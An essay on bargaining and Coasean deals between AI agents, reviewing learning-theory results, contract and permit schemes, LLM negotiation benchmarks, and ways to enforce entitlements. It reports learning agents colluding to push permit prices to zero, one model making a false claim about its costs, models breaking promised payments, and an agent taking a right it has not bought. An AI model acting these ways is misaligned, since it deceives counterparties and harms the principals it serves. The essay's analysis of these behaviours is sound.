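The textbook proof of the Coase theorem assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain or lose. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for two players who start out knowing neither their own average rewards nor each other's. They repeatedly choose from a fixed list of actions and learn the rewards only by acting, which computer scientists call a bandit problem. One player is upstream and the other downstream, like a factory that pollutes a river and a firm further down. The upstream player's reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's depends on both players' actions, so only the upstream player can harm the other.

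In the database example, let A be upstream. Each day it runs a batch either at noon, when the batch is worth 80 on average, or at night, when it is worth 68. Even after protecting itself as well as it can, B loses 50 from a noon batch and 8 from a night batch. The combined value is therefore 30 at noon and 60 at night.

A learner's regret is the amount by which its earnings fall short of what its best action would have earned. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, which many standard algorithms guarantee. If A is such a learner and B cannot pay it, A settles on noon, and every noon batch costs the pair 30. Each night batch adds 12 to A's regret R, so A can have run at most R/12 of them. Over T days, the pair's total loss is at least

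30 × (T − R/12).

If A's regret after 1,000 days is 600, A has run at most 50 night batches and the pair has lost at least 28,500. Since A's regret R grows more slowly than the number of days T, the loss grows in proportion to T, however well B learns. The general theorem requires that A has a single favourite action and that no response from B to that action can bring the total up to the best possible.

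Now let B pay A for choosing a particular action. A payment of 12 is enough to move A from noon to night, but B does not know this. The payment policy that Scheid and colleagues designed for the downstream player works as follows:

1. B picks one of A's possible actions and offers the same payment for it throughout a long block of rounds.
2. If A mostly takes the offer, B tries a lower payment in the next block. If A mostly refuses, B tries a higher one. Each block halves the range that B still has to search.
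3. B repeats the search for each of A's actions and adds a small margin to each payment, so that A will almost always accept.
4. B then uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to choose both the action to pay for and its own action, counting its reward after the payment.

B might offer 40 and then 20, both of which A accepts, then 10, which A refuses, then 15, and so on until it closes in on 12. A's principal still ends up with about 80 a day, and the cost to B's principal falls from 50 to about 20.

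B's self-interest leads to the best total here because B has to leave A as well off as A's favourite action would. B therefore keeps the total minus 80, and gets the most by paying for whichever action makes the total largest. Scheid and colleagues proved that the pair's loss never exceeds the sum of the two players' regrets, counting payments. If both regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so does the loss. When both players use a standard algorithm, the loss over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average loss per round then falls slowly, since halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

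In the simulation, two firms chose from ten output levels over 5 million rounds. Without payments, the upstream firm preferred an output of 5, but the firms' combined payoff was highest at 8, and the payment policy moved the upstream firm towards that level. Its extra output helped the downstream firm, so the payments rewarded a benefit rather than the reduction of a harm. Five million rounds would be impractical for companies negotiating through lawyers, but a busy database can handle that many queries in a day.

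The most questionable assumption is about how A learns. A must have low regret, with high probability, within every long block of constant offers, and B must know a limit on how slowly A learns. A shrewder agent might refuse 15 and every later offer below 20, so that B's search ends near 20 instead of 12. It would lose at least 3 a day by refusing. The assumption rules out such losses over a long block, even though higher payments later could more than make up for them. The proof therefore covers agents that learn from their rewards without trying to manipulate the other side's learning.

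The model is also better evidence for enforceable payments than for any particular allocation of rights. A is free to choose its action in both of the cases Scheid and colleagues compare, although they describe the first as one without property rights. The second differs in that B can pay A. In an appendix, they reverse the roles, so that B dictates A's action and A pays B to allow a different one. The same method works, provided A cannot disobey.

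*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extended the result to situations that change as the agents act, such as pollution that builds up. The right payment then depends on the current state, and the proof assumes that the agents visit every state often enough to learn about it. Helou's simulation tested a simpler fixed subsidy for a cleaner route, which raised total welfare and reduced pollution. Helou also describes later work by Scheid and others on tree-like networks of players, where payments between neighbours are enough to steer everyone to the best joint action.

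### Contracts that agents sign before they act

In Scheid and colleagues' model, B makes a new offer every round. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), agents instead agree on a schedule of payments before they start. This might help in Cleanup, one of the paper's test games, where agents earn rewards by eating apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others and the apples stop growing.

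Earlier researchers had let agents commit to actions without receiving any reward in return, but no agent would sign a contract to clean on those terms. Others had let agents give each other some of their reward, but such gifts do not change which outcomes are equilibria, because an agent that is free to keep its reward has no reason to give it away. Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts transfer reward automatically according to what happens in the game. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes the payoffs of their actions.

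One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. The contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5.

| Choices | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One defects | 0 for the defector, −3 for the other | −1.5 each |
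| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

Under the contract, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both accept it because they expect a payoff of −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

Their main theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every agent's plan is its best response from each point in the game onwards, so that empty threats have no effect. If all agents can see the full state of the game, and the proposer can write any schedule of payments up to a sufficiently high limit, every such equilibrium gives the largest possible total reward. The proof starts from the fact that the other agents will reject anything worse than playing without a contract. The proposer can therefore get at most

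the largest possible total − what the others would get without a contract.

The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that fines every departure from the best joint plan and charges the other agents a fee to sign. No other contract pays the proposer more, so it proposes one that produces the highest total payoff.

The proposer therefore takes the entire gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could add a signing fee of 1, which would leave it with 0 and the other player with −2, which is what that player would have had without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues call this clearly unfair in some settings and suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this might reduce the total reward. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, instead offered the same simple contract to agents with different abilities, to even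 out their rewards while keeping the total high.

The theorem describes equilibria but not how agents would find them. To judge a contract, the proposer has to know how everyone will behave under it, and early in training nobody has learned this. A good contract can look bad because the agents respond to it badly, and the proposer may stop offering it. Christoffersen and colleagues suspected this was why plain reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, often did poorly in their more complex games.

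Their alternative, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), splits training into two stages. For the first nine-tenths of training, the program imposes contracts at random, and the agents learn how to act under each. It then freezes that behaviour and trains the agents only to propose and accept contracts, which is easier once each contract's consequences are predictable.

Christoffersen and colleagues compared this method, MOCA, in 2023 with plain contract training, gifts, separate selfish training, and a single controller that ran all the agents to maximize their total reward. They used five games with two, four and eight agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts achieved the best possible total for every group size. In Cleanup, a game about overharvesting apples, and a game where cars had to let an ambulance merge, MOCA nearly always matched or beat the single controller,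 which had to search a much larger set of joint actions. The exception was the harvesting game with two agents, where the agents had enough room to avoid each other and did best when trained separately. MOCA also did worse than the single controller in a game about investing in a public good, where plain contract training worked well.

The researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only a number. In Cleanup, this number was the payment for each piece of waste removed, between 0 and 0.2. The experiments therefore tested whether agents could set the number in a well-chosen contract, but not whether they could write one. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) points out that general contracts are much harder to handle, because payments that depend on everyone's actions have to cover every combination of actions in every state.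 That paper instead has agents exchange fixed shares of their rewards, and measures how large the shares must be to resolve the conflict.

### Several proposers and broken promises

The 2023 theorem holds only if a single agent proposes contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues showed that when two or more agents can propose, one may use its own contract to improve what it will get by rejecting the next one, which can reduce the agents' total reward.

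Economists had already found a related problem with side payments. In a model by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, all players announce at once what they will pay for each outcome, and these pledges take effect without anyone having to accept them. According to *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), an equilibrium of the original two-player game survives only if it gives each player more than their "solo payoff", the amount they could secure if only they made pledges. The game may not produce enough to satisfy both players, so even one that began with an efficient equilibrium can end up with inefficient ones. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) explains that Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva added a stage in which players decide whether to sign what others propose.

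*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) instead has players pledge small, capped amounts over many rounds, continuing only while everyone agrees. Starting from nearly any equilibrium, this procedure can reach every division of the largest total payoff that leaves all players better off than before. A database operator could copy it by letting A and B raise their pledges by at most 1 per round. People would find this tedious, but software agents could complete hundreds of rounds quickly. The result does not determine which of the possible divisions they will reach.

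The 2023 model also leaves out breach. Its contract changes the agents' rewards directly, so they cannot break it, whereas a real agent might withhold a payment it owes. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) comes closer to this problem by making each payment conditional on the recipient's conduct, as if it were in escrow. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. A player therefore gains 0.4 by defecting against a cooperator. If each promises the other 0.5 for cooperating, neither gains by defecting, and the payments cancel out when both cooperate.

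Under this arrangement, a player might keep paying the others to do their part while planning not to do its own. In a stronger version by Liu and colleagues, a mediator combines the payments and the promised actions into one binding package, which each player accepts or declines as a whole. They proved that any finite game then has an equilibrium with the largest total. Escrow alone is not enough for this result, because the mediator must be able to hold players to the promised actions.

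Researchers have since begun testing contracts with language-model agents. Examples include *CoopEval* (2026) and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). In *CoopEval*, the agents vote on which proposed contract to consider, and all of them must sign it.

### Tradable permits

If A's batches delay hundreds of principals, a separate contract with each would be unwieldy even for software. The operator could instead limit the number of batches and issue that many permits. Agents that want to run batches would trade permits without negotiating with the principals they delay.

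Suppose the operator issues four permits a day and gives two to A and two to a third agent, C. The table shows what each additional batch is worth to its owner.

| Agent | First batch | Second batch | Third batch | Fourth batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 |

Without trading, the four batches are worth 80 + 60 + 50 + 25 = 215. C can sell one permit to A at any price between 25 and 40, which raises the total to 230. The operator does not need to know any of the figures in the table for this to happen.

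The operator does need to know the harm to set the limit. If each batch costs the delayed principals 30 in total, four permits are right, because exactly four batches are worth more than that. If each batch costs them 45, the operator should have issued three permits. Trade between A and C would not reveal the mistake, since neither bears the harm. If a single principal bore all the harm, that principal could correct the mistake by buying a permit from A for between 40 and 45 and leaving it unused. If hundreds of principals shared the harm, each would prefer someone else to buy the permit. Permits therefore combine an outcome constraint on the total with entitlements that divide it up, and bargaining improves only the division.

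Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, compare such a cap with a tax on harm. A tax requires the authority to estimate the cost of a unit of harm, whereas under a cap the agents' trades set the price. In their example, two oil refineries each earn 20 cents a litre before paying for pollution, but one emits half as much per litre as the other. With no charge for pollution, both produce as much as they can and emit about 303,000 units of greenhouse gas a day. With a charge of $190 a unit, emissions fall to about 28,700. Alternatively, the authority caps emissions at 15,000 units and sells that many permits in five daily auctions, where the higher bidder pays the other's bid.

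When each refinery bid what the permits were worth to it, the two paid $11.2 million in total, about $750 a permit, and made profits of $3.1 million and $5.3 million. Ng and colleagues then trained two learning agents to bid. Agents that each maximized their own profit brought the average price down to $100 and made about $9 million each. When the researchers rewarded them for their joint profit, the price fell to zero and they made $19.5 million together. The agents never communicated directly and saw only how many permits each held. Agents rewarded for hurting each other's profits kept the price around $550.

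The collusion left the cap intact and barely affected the value of what the refineries produced, which was about $19.5 million before permit costs in all of the first three cases. But the authority lost revenue. It also lost information, because it could infer from a price of zero that nobody needed more permits, when both refineries would have paid for them. An operator who plans to adjust the number of permits based on their price should be wary of agents that share an owner or have learned to bid low.

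These permits came from an auctioneer, so the simulation did not test trade between the refineries. Bilateral deals are still more informative than permits when one or two identifiable parties bear the harm, because those parties help set the price. Permits work better when many agents cause similar harm to many others and someone can set and enforce a reasonable limit.

### Holdouts and pooled offers

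When a decision needs everyone's consent, each holder can demand a large share of the gain. In his essay on bargaining between personal agents, Krier proposes a voluntary club as a remedy. For example, homeowners dealing with a developer would each privately enter the least they would accept, and software would turn these numbers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier claims that honesty is then the best strategy. Overstating the minimum might prevent the deal, and it would not raise the owner's own payment because everyone is paid a common clearing price.

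Whether this follows depends on how the software calculates the price. Suppose A's batch delays three principals, who each lose 10 and each hold a veto. They know only that the batch's value to A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If they report their losses honestly, they ask for 30 in total, and A accepts 70% of the time.

Suppose first that the software pays each principal the number it entered. An honest principal gains nothing from a deal, so each has a reason to enter a higher number. A principal that adds x while the others are honest gains x with probability (70 − x)/100, and does best by adding 35. When all three expect the others to add to their numbers too, each adds 17.5.

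If the software instead splits the total equally, the principals have less reason to pad, since each receives only a third of what it adds. But they still gain from a higher total, so they all prefer to ask for 65, which is what a single owner with a loss of 30 would ask.

| How the pool behaves | Total asked | Chance that A accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 30 | 70% |
| Each receives its own number | 82.5 | 17.5% |
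| All receive equal shares | 65 | 35% |

Krier's common price doubles the chance of a deal compared with paying each member the amount they name, but it does not make members honest. The pool stops them from exploiting one another and lets them act together as a monopolist. The common price has a larger advantage in larger groups. With 1,000 principals who lose 0.03 each, paying each the amount they name would produce a deal for only about one batch in 1,430, while equal shares would still produce one for 35% of batches. Faster negotiation would not change either figure.

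Equal shares work less well when the losses differ. If the three principals lose 20, 5 and 5, an honest total of 30 would give each of them 10, leaving the first worse off than with no deal. The first principal would push the total up to 80, and A would then accept only 20% of the time.

A principal can't gain by lying about its loss if the figure it reports doesn't affect its payment. For example, the operator could let A post a price of 45, with 15 for each of the three principals, and ask each to accept or refuse. But the principal that would lose 20 would refuse, and the deal would fail even though 45 is more than the combined loss of 30.

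A more elaborate scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, makes honesty optimal and completes every worthwhile deal. Each principal receives the batch's value minus the other principals' losses, and A pays the sum of all the losses. If a batch is worth 60 and three principals each lose 10, each receives 60 − 20 = 40. The scheme pays out 120 and collects 30 from A, so someone has to subsidize the remaining 90. With one principal who loses 30, the subsidy would be only 30, so more holders make the problem worse. Ng and colleagues work through the case of one buyer and one seller. With the usual payment rule, the seller has to pay to keep something it already owns, and both of their solutions require a subsidy, which agrees with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

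### Charging holders for the price they set

Krier suggests a charge, named after the economist Arnold Harberger, for people who persistently name absurd prices. Holders of an entitlement state their own price for it and regularly pay a percentage of that price. In the usual version, anyone may then buy the entitlement at the stated price. Holders who set a high price therefore pay more in charges, while those who set a low one risk losing the entitlement for less than it is worth.

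These two pressures balance at the honest price only if the operator sets the right rate. Let B state a price p for its consent to each batch, let v be B's true loss, and let the batch again be worth anything from 0 to 100 to A. If B pays a fraction t of p whether or not A buys, B does best by stating

p = 50 + v/2 − 50t.

This equals v only when t = 1 − v/100, which is the chance that A would buy at the honest price. A principal that loses 30 is honest when charged 70%, and one that loses 60 is honest when charged 40%. If the operator charges everyone 40%, the results are as follows.

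| B's true loss | Price B states with no charge | Price B states at a 40% charge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65 | 45 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 70 |

The charge lets the principal with a loss of 30 make more deals, since A now accepts 55% of the time instead of 35%. But it also leads the principal with a loss of 80 to sell to some buyers who value the batch at less than the delay costs. Krier is right that overstating becomes expensive, but with a single rate, some holders still overstate and others begin to understate. The operator also needs a rough idea of everyone's values to choose the rate well.

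The charge also falls on people who are sincere when they state a high price. In Krier's example, the family whose child has asthma would pay more than its neighbours for clean air. A family with little money might have to state a lower price and accept the diesel trucks. The operator could share the revenue equally, but the family paying more for clean air would still pay more than it got back.

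Krier's other safeguard is to make a coalition that vetoes a project compensate the people who lose by its refusal, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. This gives those people's agents a reason to exaggerate their losses, just as the veto gave the homeowners a reason to exaggerate theirs, so an outside body would have to check the claims. The homeowners would then no longer have a full veto, because they could refuse only by paying compensation that someone else had set.

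## Checking whether the agents can bargain well enough

Once the operator has recorded B's veto and arranged for payments, the result depends on the two agents. They reach the full total of 50 only if A's agent asks for consent, B's agent uses the cache, and the batch goes ahead. If B's agent sells consent for 55 but fails to use the cache, B's principal gains 55 − 50 = 5 and the total is only 30. If it uses the cache but sells consent for 25, the total is 50 but B's principal loses 5.

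One way to score a pair of agents is by the share of the available gains they capture:

(total reached − total without a deal) / (best possible total − total without a deal).

Forgetting the cache gives a score of 30/50, or 60%. Selling for 25 scores 100%, so a designer also has to compare each principal's result with what that principal would have had without a deal.

### Trading on a coloured board

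*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested language-model agents on CT-Bench, a game for two players on a four-by-four board of red and blue tiles. Both players start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Entering a tile uses up a chip of the same colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips because the start and goal tiles are green. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player who uses a chip for each move finishes with 10 chips and 70 points.

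The 80 boards differ in how much the players need each other:

- **Independent (20 boards):** each player can reach the goal with its own chips.
- **Mutually dependent (20 boards):** neither can, and each needs two chips from the other.
- **Asymmetric (40 boards):** Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

In the main version, the players cannot hand over chips. They can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and nothing forces them to keep the promise. The researchers then added three kinds of contract, which the players could negotiate before the first move:

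- **Code-enforced trading contract:** the players agree on which tiles each will pay for. A separate model writes the terms as structured data, both players approve them, and the program makes the payments. A player who cannot pay scores zero.
- **Natural-language trading contract:** the players negotiate in the same way, but a judge model rereads their conversation at each move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
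- **Points contract:** the players agree to transfer up to 20 points when one of them reaches the goal.

Six models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models) played against copies of themselves. These agents negotiated the terms in conversation, whereas Christoffersen and colleagues' trained learners chose one number in a ready-made contract.

Without contracts, the pairs earned an average of 77% of the highest possible joint score, and the models did not make 32% of the payments they promised. On asymmetric boards, no model ever left both players better off than they would have been alone.

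For example, suppose Blue has a six-move route with one red tile on it, and Red could switch to a six-move route with two blue tiles. Blue uses its chips to cover the two blue tiles, and Red covers Blue's red tile. Red finishes with 11 chips and 75 points instead of 70, and Blue gets 65 points instead of zero. To find this deal, Red's agent has to plan a new route while it negotiates. The researchers suggest that the models may have failed to do this and settled for balanced exchanges instead.

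Code-enforced trading contracts raised the joint score to 89% of the maximum. On asymmetric boards, they raised Blue's average reward by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. The contracts made Red's help dependable, but Red was rarely able to get much in return, even though it had the much better disagreement point. In 49% of these contracts on asymmetric boards, each player paid for the same number of tiles. Points contracts were less even, with only one player promised anything on 39% of asymmetric boards.

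The form of the contract mattered most on mutually dependent boards. Both players finished 79% of the time with code-enforced trading contracts, 61% with no contract, and only 46% with natural-language ones. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 1.3 tiles per player, but each player needed two, so they usually had to make further deals during the game. Under natural-language contracts, they proposed 1.4 such deals per game and accepted 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 under code-enforced ones. When models refused a further deal, they cited the existing contract in their written reasoning 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under code-enforced ones. The researchers concluded that the models relied too heavily on their informal agreements and stopped trading too soon.

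The number of deals supports this explanation well, but the written reasoning is weaker evidence because a model's stated reason may not be what caused its decision. The result is a reason to record consent in the database in fixed fields, which let an agent check exactly what it has bought.

CT-Bench tests whether agents can find and use deals when each can see the other's chips and a program enforces the contracts. It doesn't test private information, repeated dealings or different models playing each other. Most models played each board only once under each type of contract. All six models are also well behind those available in late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents would achieve.

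### Similar totals from different strategies

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people in a game where the players did have private information. Groups of three traded chips in two, three or four colours. Everyone valued green chips at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1. Each player made three offers, which the other two could accept or refuse.

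The 216 human participants played 144 games and could keep their gains as a cash bonus. The researchers then replayed the same games with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and groups of Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game. They updated their estimates of the other players' values after each response and made the offer with the highest expected profit.

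The Bayesian agents captured 74–80% of the largest possible gains, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o captured 54–69%, and Gemini 42–45%. Calculating that maximum requires knowing every player's values, so even ideal bargainers would probably fall short of it, for the reasons Myerson and Satterthwaite gave.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, whereas the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss. Other copies of the same model readily accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and the other players often refused.

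A generous agent can do well among copies of itself because it receives generous offers in return. It might do much worse against one of the Bayesian agents, but Qian and colleagues never had the groups bargain with each other. Both language models date from 2024, so the study is better evidence that agents should be tested against different opponents than it is of how generous current models are.

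### Negotiating a supply contract

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) used newer models and a problem closer to ordinary business. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 40 units or about 80. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

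Liang and Xu had each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate with copies of itself. They varied the level of demand, who made the first offer, and how patient each side was. They ran each of the 16 combinations 15 times per model, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. They set patience with a discount factor. At 0.9, for example, a deal is worth a tenth less to that side with each extra round.

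| Models | Average rounds | Share of gains captured | Share after counting delay | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Theoretical benchmark | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, but slowly. Agents can exchange several offers in seconds, so whether the delay matters depends on the setting. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test.

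The loss-making deals are more worrying because the agents had instructions to reject them. They came mostly from two older models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its deals) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. B's agent would make the same kind of mistake if it sold consent for less than the delay would cost.

The agents also split the gains more evenly than theory predicts. Under the benchmark, a buyer much less patient than the seller should have received about 13% of the gains, but it got 40%. A much more patient buyer should have received about 91% but got 71%. Red's failure to profit from its position in CT-Bench is consistent with this. If agents treat entitlements similarly, giving B a veto may move less money to B's principal than Nash's solution implies. Neither study tested this directly, though,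 as every failed negotiation in Liang and Xu's study left both sides with zero.

### The advantage of answering first

It made little difference who opened the supply negotiations. Buyers received 54.1% of the gains when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did.

The order of offers mattered much more when one buyer could choose among several sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where assistant agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers. The assistants asked businesses' agents about prices and services, received proposals and paid for one. Depending on the model, they chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. The researchers concluded that the assistants were taking the first acceptable offer without comparing it with others.

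In such a market, a business gains more from replying quickly than from lowering its price. Longer lists of search results didn't help the assistants either. When the number of results in one restaurant market rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (though it was running with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

If several agents offer to sell A some of their quota, the operator could reduce this advantage by collecting their offers for a few seconds and delivering them together in random order. That would remove the reward for speed, although A's agent would still have to compare the prices.

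### When one agent is stronger

Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, it earned $931 on average and left the buyer 35% of the gains. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, it earned $680 and left the buyer 52%. The unequal pairs captured about as much of the total gains as equal ones, so an operator who measured only the total would not have noticed the difference in how the gains were divided.

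General capability is a less reliable guide to how well an agent bargains when the models come from different companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when selling to the OpenAI and Google flagships. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. An agent that bargains well with copies of itself may do badly against another company's agent, and its results may depend on whether it is buying or selling.

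Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget, let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. The agents negotiated without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose results counted.

In two parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. Comparing sales of the same items, Anthropic estimated that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

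The participants hardly noticed the gap between the two models. They rated both models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who were represented once by each model preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher initial asking prices. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and strangers with more at stake might check their deals more carefully. Still, an operator should not rely on complaints to reveal that one agent is consistently losing to another, and equal starting budgets would not correct the gap.

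### Evidence from newer models

Tests of models released in 2026 suggest that bargaining ability still varies. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated business for a year and negotiated with different types of counterpart. The negotiation results depended more on how the agent bargained than on how difficult its counterpart was.

Newer models can still try to make deals that lose them money. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept such offers even though it knew its own value or cost. In one conversation between two copies of the model, a safeguard blocked the trade and both got nothing. In another negotiation, between different models, an agent made a false claim about its costs. These examples don't show how often current models make such mistakes, but they are a reason to check newer models rather than assume they are safe.

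*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rated 39 models on bargaining, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. It used Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. These scores can help a principal choose an agent, but they measure relative strength, so they don't show how much of the available gains a pair of agents would capture or how often one would accept a loss.

### Choosing an agent is also a strategic decision

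If stronger agents win better terms, each principal has a reason to buy one, even if the extra spending only shifts money from one principal to another. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat this choice as a game played before the agents meet. They argue that a mediator, such as the platform, should influence which agents people deploy.

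In their example, two principals each choose between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. The second principal can also buy a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position.

| Agents | First principal | Second principal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both cheap, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

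If the platform does nothing, both principals choose cheap models and the second principal buys the tool, although both would do better with strong models and no tool. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models and the total rises to 8.47. But the second principal is slightly worse off than before the ban, so it might reasonably object.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from bargaining among 13 older models. Limiting both sides to a selection of Google's models raised the predicted total by 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for principals who followed the recommendation, raised it by 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original total. These figures are calculated from past results, and no principals actually made these choices.

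If the platform had left one more Google model on the list, the principals could have settled on a worse result than they would have with no restriction. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that a badly chosen intervention could discourage innovation or unfairly disadvantage some principals. The platform also needs to know how well each pair of agents performs together. It can learn this by testing the agents, without asking the principals for their private values, but it would have to repeat the tests as new models appear.

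### Four acceptance checks

Before letting agents trade real entitlements, the operator can test them on invented cases. It knows the values in these cases, so it can calculate the best possible result, which it cannot do once the agents negotiate for real principals.

| Check | How to run it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gains captured | Compare the total reached with the best possible total | The agents agree but miss options such as the cache |
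| Deals worse than no deal | Compare each principal's result with its disagreement point | Either side accepts a loss |
| Sensitivity to the first offer | Repeat each case with the other agent opening, and change the order in which rival offers arrive | The price or the chosen seller changes |
| Loss to a stronger counterpart | Replace one agent with a stronger one, then swap their roles | The weaker agent's principal loses much of its gain |

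Some of the cases should be ones where the agents should not make a deal. Every supply negotiation offered a possible gain, so the 98.9% agreement rate does not show that the agents would refuse a bad deal. The operator could lower the value of A's batch to 20, below the 30 it costs B, and check that B's agent refuses every offer A can afford.

In the test with a stronger counterpart, the operator should measure how the weaker agent's gain changes. If the price of B's consent falls from 55 to 40, the total gain stays at 50, but the gain to B's principal falls from 25 to 10. The operator has to decide how large a loss is acceptable, because neither bargaining theory nor these experiments provide a limit.

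It takes many trials to show that an agent rarely makes loss-making deals. If it makes none in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The flagship models Liang and Xu tested made none in 720 negotiations, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.4%. At that upper limit, about 40 deals a day would lose money in a database that handled 10,000 daily.

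B's principal can prevent many of these by running a simple program of its own that rejects any price below 30. The program works only if the principal has estimated its loss correctly, and it does not help the agent find a better deal.

The operator can also check the agents' messages. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, placed a program between two agents to check each message against the negotiation's rules before delivering it. The checks made the results less variable in 30 trials per condition with each of two models. They also tested an auction in which honest bidding is the best strategy. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other bid close to its value but matched it exactly in only one of 30 trials. The item still went to the right bidder in every trial, but an operator who uses such an auction should test how the agents bid rather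 than assume they will follow the best strategy.

If the agents fail these checks, the operator can give them an easier task before abandoning bargaining. For example, it can set a fixed price that each agent only has to accept or refuse. If the price is well chosen, this can still achieve most of the attainable gain. B's agent would still have to know what the delay costs its principal, but it would no longer lose money for being the weaker negotiator.

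## Enforcing entitlements against agents that could ignore them

An agent that bargains well may still take what it has not bought. When B holds a veto, A pays 55 to run a batch worth 80. If A's agent could run the batch without asking, A's principal would keep all 80, and B's principal would lose 50 because, without warning, it would have no cache.

The operator can make it impossible to run the batch without permission, or make A's principal pay for running it. The operator can also rely on A's agent to respect B's right when nothing forces it to. The agent's own respect for that right matters most for AI systems powerful enough to escape both checks and penalties.

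### Permission as a token

Since the 1960s, computer scientists have controlled access to files and programs with capabilities. A capability in this sense is a permission stored as a token, a piece of data that names a resource and what the holder may do with it. The agent cannot forge the token, which covers limited acts for a limited time, and the operator can revoke it. A program outside the AI model checks the token, so the agent cannot gain access by writing a persuasive message.

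Suppose B sells consent to a batch that runs from 14:00 to 15:00 at up to 500 queries a minute. One common way to build the token works as follows:

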